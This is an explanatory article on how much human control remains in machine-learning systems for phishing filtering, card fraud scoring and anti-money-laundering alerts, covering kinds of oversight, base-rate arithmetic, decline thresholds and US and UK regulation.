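# How much human control remains in machine-learning systems used in banking, medical monitoring and security

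## What partial human control of a learning system means

Partial human control means that a machine carries out some steps of a task alone and people decide, limit or correct the others. The machine here is a learning system, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Banks use learning systems to pick out card payments that look fraudulent. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are getting worse, police forces use them to compare faces in a street with a list of wanted people, and companies use them to watch their networks for intruders. People usually keep some of this work, but which part they keep and how much their involvement helps vary a great deal.

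A fully autonomous system, by contrast, carries out the whole task, including the action that has consequences, with no person approving or supervising individual cases. Anyone who proposes to move from partial control to full autonomy needs to know what people currently contribute. Their contribution is easier to see when a decision is divided into steps than when it is treated as a single event.

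### One decision in five steps

One example is a filter against phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into handing over passwords or money. When a message arrives for someone in a company's accounts department, five things can happen to it.

1. Sense. The filter takes in the sender's address, the links, the wording and the attachment. People choose beforehand which data the filter may use, and an employee who reports a strange message by hand adds information that the filter lacked.
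2. Score. A model turns the data into a number, say between 0 and 1, for how closely the message resembles past phishing. People rarely take part in this step, although an analyst can form a separate opinion before looking at the number.
3. Decide. The filter compares the score with a threshold, which is the score above which a system raises an alert or acts. An analyst could make this choice instead, with the score as one piece of evidence.
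4. Act. The message goes into quarantine, where the employee will not see it. A person can carry out this step, or can have a few minutes in which to stop it.
5. Correct. Someone discovers that the message was a genuine invoice and releases it.

Sensing, scoring, deciding and acting follow a division that engineers have used since Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). They split the work a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action, so that designers could choose how far to automate each part separately. Their list ends with the action, but correction should be a separate stage because much human control comes after the action and because some actions are harder to undo than others. For example, an invoice that arrives an hour late does little harm, while a dose of medicine stays in the body.

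Talk about what "the AI" did can easily blur the difference between scoring and deciding. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), treats a prediction as the primary output of an AI system and notes that recommendations, decisions and actions can follow it. A score of 0.93 leads to quarantine only because people chose 0.9 as the threshold and connected that threshold to the quarantine folder.

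### Four kinds of control

People can keep control in four ways, which are quickest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under approval control, the system does not act until a person agrees. The filter scores the message and queues it for an analyst, but the message stays in the employee's inbox until the analyst approves the quarantine. The safety of approval control therefore depends on how safe it is to do nothing. Leaving an invoice in the inbox does no harm, but leaving a phishing attempt there exposes the employee to it.

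Under intervention control, the machine acts unless a person stops it. For example, the analyst gets a notice that the filter will quarantine a message in ten minutes, and can cancel the quarantine. If the analyst does nothing, it goes ahead. If the system instead acts within milliseconds of scoring the message, nobody can intervene in the individual case, even if the manual allows for it.

Correction control lets people review and reverse a decision after it has taken effect. For example, an email filter quarantines a message at once, and a person can release it later. This works only if somebody notices the mistake, which is difficult with quarantined email because an employee waiting for an invoice may not know that it arrived.

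Settings control is the most distant of the four. People choose the thresholds, limits, updates and off switch, but they do not see each decision. A security chief can set the threshold at 0.9 and exempt messages from the company's own bank without ever opening an email. This role has a long history in aviation. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how airliner autopilots and fly-by-wire controls turned people from direct operators into "parameter adjusters", who set boundaries and leave execution to the machine.

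Approval, intervention and something close to correction appear on a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in the 1970s for undersea robots. In a revised version on PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, the computer at level 5 performs an action if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human disapproves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Informing is weaker than correction control, because a person who learns of an action but cannot reverse it has no control over it.

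Most real systems combine several kinds of human control. The phishing filter might immediately quarantine every message scoring above 0.9, hold those between 0.6 and 0.9 for an analyst's approval, and let any employee ask for a message to be released. The security chief chooses the settings for all of these steps.

A person can hold one of these positions on paper without being able to use it. Liu and Xu argue that for what they call meaningful human control, people must understand how the system reaches its decisions and have effective ways to intervene. In their example, a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change the result through the tool, and the change must take effect. AI Standards Hub, describing standards work on the controllability of AI systems, adds that the designer should identify the exact points at which control can pass between the system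 and a person. A filter with a "cancel" button would not meet this requirement if there were no agreed point at which to press it.

### "In the loop", "on the loop" and the levels of automation

Much of the literature uses the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, defines them most neatly. With a human in the loop, the application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. With a human on the loop, it can normally complete tasks with little or no human intervention. These terms roughly match approval control and intervention control, respectively.

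Other authors define these terms differently. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, count a human as in the loop if that person influences most or all of the system's decisions, a looser test than requiring the person to confirm each one. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which repeats definitions that a European Union expert group published in 2019, uses "on the loop" for intervention during the system's design and monitoring once it runs, which is closer to settings control. The editorial *Humans in the loop* applies its title phrase to any human oversight, intervention or collaboration at "strategic points".

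*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a model in an overcrowded hospital that classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care. Under full automation, the patient cannot get in. In the version that the guide labels "on the loop", a nurse who knows the patient's history and symptoms judges the output wrong and overrides it. The label does not specify what would have happened if the nurse had been busy with somebody else, which is what matters most to the patient. The nurse had approval control if the patient would have waited, and intervention control if the hospital would have turned the patient away.

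Gipiškis and colleagues list six levels of automation from the ISO/IEC standard, which has a longer scale. With no automation, the operator fully controls the system. With assistance, the system helps an operator. In partial automation, some sub-functions run by themselves while an outside agent stays in control. In conditional automation, the system sustains a specific performance while an outside agent stands ready to take over. In high automation, the system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and in full automation it performs the entire mission without intervention.

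ISO/IEC reserve the word "autonomy" for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. Under this definition, a phishing filter that quarantines a million messages unsupervised is automated, and it would become autonomous only if it could start filtering something else on its own. Ordinary usage is looser, and "fully autonomous" as defined at the start corresponds to what the standard calls full automation.

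The four kinds of control fit these vocabularies only roughly:

| Kind of control | If the person does nothing | Usual label | Nearest level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action does not happen | In the loop | Assistance or partial automation |
| Intervention | The action goes ahead | On the loop | Conditional automation |
| Correction | The action stands | No settled label | High or full automation |
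| Settings | The machine goes on acting under the old settings | No settled label; sometimes "on the loop" | High or full automation |

### Asking about autonomy step by step

Giving a whole system a single autonomy level is convenient but can mislead. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) collect criticisms of this practice in *INSYTE*. Sectors define their levels differently. For example, a level 3 car has a human as its fallback, but a level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not. People can also mistake a low level for low risk, even where the surroundings change so fast that the human operator struggles to keep the system safe.

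Porter and colleagues rate a system on eight dimensions, two of which concern human control. One is independence from intervention, meaning how often a person has to step in. The other is independence from oversight, which ranges from continuous monitoring, through a check at the end of each mission, to an audit only after an accident. A system may need hardly any intervention and still need frequent monitoring, for instance because the law requires it. Porter and colleagues also distinguish outputs that inform a human decision from outputs that direct it. Approval control can easily conceal this difference, because an analyst has to click whether the screen shows "score 0.93" or "quarantine this message", but has to form a judgement only in the first case.

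According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers of surgical robots mostly apply machine learning to one part of the process, such as identifying organs in an image, tracking the surgeon's instruments or predicting how long an operation will take. Some work on a single skill, such as suturing a cut. Software may identify an organ without human help while the surgeon still controls the operation as a whole, so whether such a machine is autonomous can be usefully answered only for a specific step.

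The same holds for the phishing filter. It senses and scores alone under every arrangement described above. The company determines whether it also decides and acts alone, and could change that in an afternoon without changing the model.

Liu and Xu would have a company choose the level of human control according to risk. They would let a machine work alone on routine tasks such as data entry, require human supervision for moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to people in high-stakes uses such as surgical robots. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) also asks for oversight in proportion to the risk.

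Risk alone does not determine which kind of oversight is suitable, however. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also match oversight to risk, and they describe supervision "on the loop" as suited to low-risk systems. Yet they also place financial fraud detection under this kind of supervision, although they call finance highly sensitive. They argue that monitoring and occasional intervention can reduce the risk without slowing operations. Speed and volume can therefore rule out approval control even where the stakes are high enough to justify it.

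### Models that keep learning and models that stand still

A "learning system" can be a model that stays fixed once in use or one that keeps learning. Many models are fixed. To update one, developers collect new data, train a new version, test it, and put it into service once somebody approves it. Other models continue to train incrementally during operation, which ISO/IEC calls continuous learning. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Porter and colleagues, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because "may" makes adaptiveness optional, the definition includes fixed models too.

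The difference between a fixed model and one that learns in use matters most for settings control. When a fixed model is updated, the security chief can run last month's email through the old and new versions, compare the results and refuse the change. A model that learns in use changes without this check unless its designers build one in. Suppose the chief set the threshold at 0.9 in January because nearly everything above it was phishing. By June the model has changed and a different sort of message may score 0.9, so the threshold may have a different effect even though nobody has touched it.

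A fixed model also has a drawback, because criminals rewrite their messages and the model will keep checking for last year's wording until people approve a replacement. A company can reduce this problem by updating the model often, but that requires more frequent testing.

"Adaptive" is a broader term than "learning in use". Porter and colleagues count a system as somewhat adaptive if it responds to change with a few tactics fixed in advance, and they put learning during operation at the top of the scale they use. For example, a filter adapts without learning if it follows a human-written rule to tighten its threshold whenever the company is under attack.

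### The arithmetic of rare events

Fraud, intrusion and sudden illness are rare compared with the ordinary events around them, and this affects the work of everyone who reviews a machine's alerts. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are phishing. Its filter has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the phishing messages. It also mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless messages, and these are called false positives. The filter therefore flags 900 phishing messages and 9,990 harmless ones.

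| | Phishing | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 alerts, 900 are correct, which is about 8%. This share is the positive predictive value. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share of real cases) ÷ (sensitivity × share of real cases + false positive rate × share of harmless cases).

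With the numbers above, that is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.083. False alerts far outnumber true ones because there are 999 harmless messages for every phishing attempt, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the harmless messages produces many false alerts.

If the filter caught every phishing message, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 8% to 9%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how reliable the alerts are either, since the filter classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The share of correct alerts, called the positive predictive value, depends much more on how common phishing is. If 10% of messages were phishing, 91% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. A figure from a trial with many real cases will therefore not hold in a setting where they are rare.

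If an analyst needs three minutes for each alert, 10,890 alerts take about 545 hours, or 68 eight-hour shifts, and about 62 of those shifts are spent on harmless messages. Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the filter flags only 0.1% of harmless messages but catches 70% of the phishing. There are now 700 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about 41% are correct, and checking them takes fewer than 11 shifts. The filter also misses 300 phishing messages instead of 100. Whether that is a good exchange is a matter of judgement, not calculation, because it depends on how the harm from a missed attack compares with the value of an analyst's day. People make that judgement when they choose the threshold, even if they don't think of it that way.

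The kind of control determines who bears the burden of false alerts. Under approval control, the analysts lose time to them and the employees hardly notice. If the filter quarantines messages at once and people only correct it afterwards, the senders and recipients of 9,990 harmless messages have to wait until somebody finds the mistake.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Human reviewers may not judge each alert on its merits. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and aversion bias, the tendency to reject its suggestions on principle. Either bias can make the combined result worse than the machine's output alone, so adding a person to a process does not automatically improve it.

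Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false ones. Unlike aversion bias, it can develop through repetition alone, whatever a person thinks of machines. At a positive predictive value of 8%, an analyst dismisses on average about eleven harmless alerts for every real attack, and the twelfth alert will probably not always get as much attention as the first.

Cutting false alerts eases reviewers' fatigue, but it can also lead them to stop reading the messages. When 98 of every 100 alerts are correct, a reviewer who approves them all unread will look almost as accurate as one who reads everything. The company can't tell the two apart from its records, because both approve nearly every alert. To find out whether its reviewers are reading, it would have to slip in messages for which it already knows the right answer.

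## Card fraud scoring, where the machine decides each payment

People can't spend three minutes on each card payment, as the analyst in the phishing example did on each alert, because the shopper is waiting and there are too many payments to read. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, cardholders made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or some 3,500 a second. About 17 million of them, one in 6,500, were fraudulent. Software therefore decides whether to approve each payment. People mostly act before the decision, by choosing the settings, or after it, by correcting mistakes.

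### From purchase to answer

Suppose somebody buys headphones online for $200. The shop's bank sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment within seconds, according to the financial technology site FF News.

The payment request contains a few facts, such as the amount and the shop, and the bank adds what it knows of the customer's habits. *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, by engineers at the British online bank Monzo, describes this stage. Monzo's system works out some facts on the spot, such as the reference on the payment. It keeps others nearly up to date, such as the customer's spending that day, and occasionally recalculates those that change slowly, such as a year's spending. Engineers can set a time limit, after which the system scores the payment using whatever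 facts it has loaded, even if some are missing.

Card networks also supply scores. In its Advanced Authorization service, Visa examines more than 500 attributes of a payment in about one millisecond and sends a risk score to the issuing bank, which makes the decision. Mastercard said an improved version of its own service takes under 50 milliseconds. That service helps banks score 143 billion payments a year.

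Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026) describes three kinds of fraud-scoring model. Gradient boosted trees combine many small decision trees and depend on features that people design, such as average spending over 30 days. Recurrent neural networks read a customer's payments in order and carry forward information from earlier ones. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, process the whole history at once. Visa tested a transformer on North American payments made without the physical card. At a false-positive ratio of 5 to 1, it caught more than five times as much fraud by value as a tree model already in use. If that ratio means five genuine payments were flagged for each fraudulent one, about 17% of the transformer's alerts were correct.

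The system must then turn the score into a decision. At Monzo, programs called detectors estimate what kind of fraud may be happening and how likely it is. Separate programs propose responses, from a warning screen to an investigation, and a final program chooses among them. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) bases the choice on just two thresholds, which each institution sets. The bank approves payments that score below the lower threshold, declines those above the upper one, and sends those in between for review.

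For a card payment, "review" usually has to mean asking the customer for more proof, such as a one-time passcode or a tap in the bank's app. European rules call this strong customer authentication. According to the EBA and ECB, only 40% of electronic card payments went through it in 2024, partly because contactless payments can be exempt.

FF News' *Visa harnesses real-time deep learning to enhance transaction processing* describes a service in which Visa's model approves or declines payments for a bank whose systems are offline.

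### Where to put the cut-off

The choice between approving and declining has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and C the cost of declining a genuine payment. The expected costs are:

- approve: p × L
- decline: (1 − p) × C

Declining is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the rule is to decline when

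p > C ÷ (C + L).

If a wrongful decline costs $10, the cut-off falls quickly as the payment grows:

| Loss if fraudulent (L) | Decline when p is above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 33% |
| $200 | 4.8% |
| $5,000 | 0.2% |

The bank should decline the headphones payment at a 5% probability of fraud, even though 19 out of 20 such payments are genuine. It should approve a $20 purchase even at 30%. Approving riskier small payments also gives criminals a reason to steal small sums. The EBA and ECB put the average fraudulent card payment at €76 and suggest that low values may reflect attempts to avoid detection or authentication.

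The last row of the table shows the formula's first weakness, which is that C varies from payment to payment. Flinter (2026) says in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* that expensive but rare purchases, such as a wedding ring, cause many false positives in current models. A fixed C of $10 would make this worse, because the bank would decline a $5,000 ring at a fraud probability of 0.2%. A customer whose card is declined at the jeweller's may well stop using it. If the bank sets C at $200 to account for this, the cut-off rises to 3.8%. But C is hard to measure, because the bank has no direct record of what it loses when a customer quietly switches to another card.

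L depends on whose losses are counted. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, merchants bore 49.9% of fraud losses on debit cards from larger US banks in 2023, the issuing banks 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. A bank that counted only its own average share of a $200 fraud would set L at about $57 and the cut-off at 15%. Payments with a fraud probability between 4.8% and 15% would then go through because merchants and cardholders bear most of the loss.

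L can also exceed the amount of the payment. Criminals test stolen card numbers in bulk, and approving a $2 test shows them that the card works. The formula doesn't account for later fraud on that card.

It also needs p to be a true probability, meaning that about 5% of the payments given a 5% chance of fraud are fraudulent. Visa's two-digit score for online payments only ranks them by risk until somebody checks how much fraud occurs at each score.

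Finally, the formula leaves out the option of asking the customer for proof. Suppose asking costs $1 per genuine customer, in delay and abandoned purchases, and stops 80% of frauds. For a $200 payment with C still at $10, asking is the cheapest choice when p is between 0.6% and 18%. Two thresholds then replace the single cut-off of 4.8%, and the bank checks most doubtful payments instead of declining them. If criminals get better at obtaining passcodes and the check stops only half of frauds, the range shrinks to between 1% and 8%. The bank must then decline many payments that it could previously have checked.

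### What people still do

Bank staff control the settings. They choose the thresholds and write rules around the score. For instance, a rule might require proof of identity for any payment to a shop outside the EEA, where the EBA and ECB found card fraud rates about seventeen times the domestic rate. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) proposes a fraud model for online banking in which developers set the threshold during testing and keep it constant in live use. Monzo's engineers can test a new control on past payments before they release it.

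A faulty control could send every payment at the bank to a fraud investigation, so each type of action can have a rate limit. Once the system reaches the limit, it stops applying that action and alerts an engineer. The engineer supervises the volume of interventions rather than individual decisions. Some real fraud may go through unchallenged until the fault is fixed.

Changing the model takes longer than changing a rule. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Visa's fraud detectors typically go several months between updates, while shops and cardholders can change their behaviour within weeks. The researchers left four detectors unchanged and added a small model that adjusts each score using summaries of recent behaviour, which a weekly job can refresh. In live use, this improved Visa's main business measure, whose definition is confidential, by 9% to 14%.

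Language models helped design those summaries by proposing which behaviour to track and how to group similar merchants, work that people would otherwise do. The researchers decided beforehand to keep a proposal only if it raised the business measure on separate test data and passed set checks. No language model takes part in live scoring, because Visa needs speed and the same answer every time from the same data. Part of the human role therefore shifted from designing the features to setting the test that a design must pass.

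The customer comes closest to having approval control. When the bank texts "Was this you?" before releasing a payment, the payment does not go through until the customer replies. The customer knows whether they are making the purchase, which no model can work out with certainty.

Customers also start most corrections, by disputing a payment they don't recognise. Staff then investigate and decide on a refund. This is closer to ordinary casework than to money-laundering reviews, where an analyst starts with the machine's alert about a suspicious account. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counts 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025, with losses of £594.9 million, and notes that banks refund almost all such cases. Correction is less dependable in the wider EEA, where the EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, with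 shares as low as 12% in some countries and above 87% in others.

Refunds correct wrongly approved payments fairly well. Wrongly declined payments are harder to correct because, although the customer can try again, the item may have sold out by then, as can happen with concert tickets.

### Why a declined payment keeps its secret

A bank usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment when the cardholder complains some weeks later. If it declines a payment, no money moves and there is nothing to complain about. A criminal whose payment is declined gives up or tries another card, and a genuine customer may do the same, so the bank's records look identical in both cases unless somebody contacts the cardholder.

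Official statistics have the same gap. UK Finance counts a confirmed case only where somebody lost money. It reports separately that the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, more than twice the amount stolen. But counting a decline that nobody followed up as prevented fraud assumes that the decline was correct. Approval rates do not show how many declines were wrong either. FF News gives an average of 96.3% for one Visa service, but the remaining 3.7% may include customers who lacked the money.

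Developers train a fraud model on payments with known outcomes, most of which an earlier model approved. If the earlier model declined nearly all purchases from a certain kind of foreign shop, the new one has few examples of honest customers there. It may therefore keep declining their purchases, and no complaint will correct it. Lenders face the same problem in automated credit decisions, since they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

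A bank can find out whether some declined payments were genuine by texting the cardholders. It could also approve a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline. Suppose it would normally decline 100,000 payments a month, approves 1,000 of them at random, and finds that 300 were fraudulent. It can then estimate that about 70% of the 100,000, or 70,000 a month, come from genuine customers. At the EEA average of €76 per fraudulent payment, the experiment would cost about €23,000 a month. That may be a low price for the information, but the bank would be knowingly allowing some fraud and should bear the loss itself.

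### When the customer makes the payment

Fraud models compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour because the typical card fraudster has the customer's card number but not their spending habits. This method suits most card fraud, since the criminal rather than the customer gave the payment order in more than 90% of it by value, according to the EBA and ECB.

Authorisation "does not necessarily equal informed intent", as The Paypers, a payments news site, puts it. A customer who has been tricked into paying into a fake investment uses their own phone, enters their own password and, if the bank asks "Was this you?", truthfully answers yes. All the evidence that normally clears a customer is present, but the customer is wrong about where the money is going.

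This kind of deception is most common in bank transfers, where it accounted for 74% of fraud by value across the EEA at the latest count. UK losses from payments that customers were tricked into making rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. They rose another 22% year on year in the first half of 2026, while losses from unauthorised payments fell 2%, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. Better defences against impostors are probably part of the reason, since criminals who can't impersonate the customer can still persuade the customer to pay.

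UK Finance describes criminals who trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, then use them to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on another phone. The customer did not authorise the purchases that follow, but did give away the passcode that was supposed to prevent them.

Extra identity checks do not help when the real customer is making the payment. Warnings may not work either, because people who trust the recipient tend to pay anyway, and UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal. The Paypers describes a different approach, in which the bank telephones the customer and listens for signs of pressure or a rehearsed story. The machine selects the cases, and a person investigates them. Each call takes minutes, so this is practical for a large transfer but hardly for a purchase such as a pair of headphones.

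### Governing decisions that nobody sees

Since no employee sees the individual decisions, a bank has to supervise the model as a whole. In the United States, the main official guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the standard since 2011, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

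Before using a model, a bank would normally validate it by checking its design, assumptions and data, and comparing its output with what actually happened. If the bank urgently needs the model before these checks are finished, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change. For fraud scores, declined payments make the comparison with real outcomes difficult. A validator who looks only at approved payments will learn how much fraud the model missed, but almost nothing about the honest customers whose payments it declined.

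SR 26-2 also keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who did not build the model. These experts need enough knowledge to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get changes made. In a fraud team, such an expert might ask why the cut-off for the purchase of a $5,000 ring assumes that a wrongful decline costs $10, and should be able to delay the release until someone can answer.

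The same principles apply to models a bank buys from outside suppliers, including those behind a card network's scores. The bank may never see the code or the training data, but it can still check the scores against its own fraud records.

The guidance is not binding, and it states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of models. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law. Banks now have more freedom to fit their checks to the risk, but staff who object when the business side wants to skip a check have less to cite.

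SR 26-2's definition of a model also excludes rules with no statistical theory behind them. A hand-written rule to decline all payments from one country may therefore fall outside it, even if that rule turns away more honest customers than the fraud score does. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces new content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, on the ground that they are new and changing fast. Banks must choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

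That boundary may be hard to apply to card fraud. Mastercard describes its new model as generative AI because it learns by predicting the next transaction, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The company plans to combine it with its existing security models. If the combined system produces an ordinary risk score, a bank could argue either that SR 26-2 covers it or that it does not, because the guidance does not define generative AI.

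## Money-laundering alerts, where an analyst decides

Money laundering means disguising criminal money as legitimate income. Banks look for it in patterns of payments over days or weeks, and their main duty when they find a suspicious pattern is to report it to the authorities. A person therefore has time to judge each alert, unlike with a card payment. Software selects the accounts to review, and an analyst traditionally decides whether anything is wrong.

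### From an alert to a report

Suppose a market trader deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some criminals split larger sums into smaller deposits to avoid this. The practice, known as structuring, is itself a crime. The trader's deposits fit this pattern, but they may just be the takings from a good week.

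The bank's monitoring system first has to detect the deposits. A simple rule might flag any account with three cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 in a week. Adaptive software compares the deposits with the trader's past activity and that of similar customers. In a 2020 report on 11 banks, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that one small bank paid about $7,200 a year for rule-based software, while a larger one paid about $33,000 for the adaptive kind.

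Some banks combine rules with a learned model. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules and then had a learned model score the resulting alerts. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) proposes two uses for such a model: suppressing false alerts and moving the most suspicious ones to the top of the queue. Because the model scores only alerts that the rules produce, it can't find a launderer whom all the rules missed.

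A first analyst can then close the alert as harmless, keep monitoring the account, or escalate it (*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026). Last summer's deposits may be enough to clear the trader. If they aren't, an investigator builds a case from identity documents, account history, login data and earlier alerts. Someone more senior, or a committee at some banks, decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. In the United States, banks must file the first report on a customer within 30 days of detecting the activity.

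This is approval control: if nobody does anything, no report goes out, and a guilty trader can carry on.

### Whether the law requires a person

Among other cases, a US bank must file a report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Release Updated SAR Guidance* (2025), regulators confirmed in October 2025 that deposits near the $10,000 limit do not by themselves require a report. Software can easily detect the amounts the trader deposits, but deciding the trader's purpose takes judgement.

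The duty to report falls on the bank, not on a particular employee. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, described the usual stages of review in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), but said banks don't have to follow them. It also said monitoring can range from fully manual to fully automated.

US law requires people to be responsible for the system as a whole. Each bank must appoint somebody to oversee daily compliance. Under a 2020 statute, the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme must "be performed by persons in the United States", and FinCEN (2026) has proposed that the responsible individual be located there. None of these provisions requires a person to read each alert or sign each report. Such review and sign-off are matters of practice and legal advice. *Agentic AI* (2025), by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, recommends human sign-off on every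 report.

UK law requires a human decision at one specific point. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a bank must appoint an individual as its nominated officer, who must consider any suspicion an employee reports internally and determine whether there are grounds for suspecting money laundering. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the officer commits an offence by failing to pass on a well-founded suspicion to the National Crime Agency. This decision comes after most alerts have already been closed, and an alert is not itself an internal report. If software closes the alert on the trader, no employee may ever form a suspicion, and the officer will have nothing to consider.

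### How few alerts lead to a report

According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, the US banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The institute represents banks, which have an interest in showing that the rules waste their time. But the figures may overstate how often alerts led to reports because, as FinCEN points out, the alerts concerned only money laundering, while the reports also covered fraud.

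Individual banks can be far from this average. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports, equal to about 0.1% of the alerts. GAO warns that the 11 banks it examined do not represent the industry. Still, a reporting rate of a few per cent of alerts or less is consistent with the false positive rates of 95% to 98% that *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* cites.

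The first analyst rules out most alerts. In the same industry survey, banks filed reports on 42% of the alerts that they had turned into cases. Out of 10,000 alerts, analysts would close roughly 9,050 at first review and turn 950 into cases, about 400 of which would lead to reports.

A report also records only a suspicion. Banks that kept records said a median of 4% of their reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. This understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. GAO cites a FinCEN figure that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all reports by late 2019. Neither figure shows how many of the reported customers were laundering money, and a bank rarely finds out. When its staff call an alert "correct", they usually mean that a colleague agreed with it.

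### One model in live use

That weakness affects the evidence on learned models. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A learned model picks out the accounts, and a language model writes an explanation of each alert. The system ran live for one month with three full-time analysts. Its developers reported these results:

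| | Earlier rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share judged correct | 61% | 89% |
| Correct alerts (calculated) | 129 | 269 |
| False alerts (calculated) | 82 | 33 |

If these figures are right, the analysts found twice as many money mules while having to clear fewer than half as many innocent customers. But nobody outside the project measured them, and the figures for the earlier rules combine five separate reports, so the comparison may not be like for like.

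The explanations are a bigger problem for the comparison, because an analyst who has just read a persuasive case against a customer is more likely to agree that the customer is suspicious, whether or not the model is any better. The analysts said the explanations gave "clear guidance into why an alert is classified as higher risk". The developers could have had other analysts judge the same accounts without the explanations, to separate their influence from any improvement in the model.

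### What a higher threshold saves

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time analysts working 160 hours a month. The co-founder of Flagright, a company that sells software for this work, mentions an average of about five minutes per alert. At that rate, the bank would need about five analysts. FinCEN allowed 20 minutes just to decide whether an escalated case merits a report, and another 25 to document a decision not to file.

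The bank could save time by using a model to score the alerts and closing the lowest-scoring ones unread. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. The table applies those figures to the example, assuming that 400 of the 10,000 alerts deserve a report. The middle row shows a more cautious setting that misses 1% of the suspicious cases, which is an invented figure.

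| Alerts closed unread | Analyst hours | Full-time analysts | Suspicious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 31 | 0 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 4,000 | 25 | 4 |
| Lowest-scoring 51% | 2,450 | 15 | 80 |

Saving the first 1,000 hours means missing only one case for every 250 hours saved. Going from the middle row to the last one saves another 1,550 hours but misses 76 more cases, or one for every 20 hours. When the bank's managers set the threshold, they decide whether a report to the police is worth 20 hours of an analyst's time.

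The bank can estimate how many suspicious cases it is missing by having analysts read a random sample of the closed alerts. Reading 5% of the 5,100 alerts closed in the last row would take about 128 hours a month and turn up around four suspicious cases, which suggests 80 in total. With so few cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 200, so the bank would need several months of samples before relying on the estimate. This is still easier than approving suspect card payments at random, because it takes only analysts' time.

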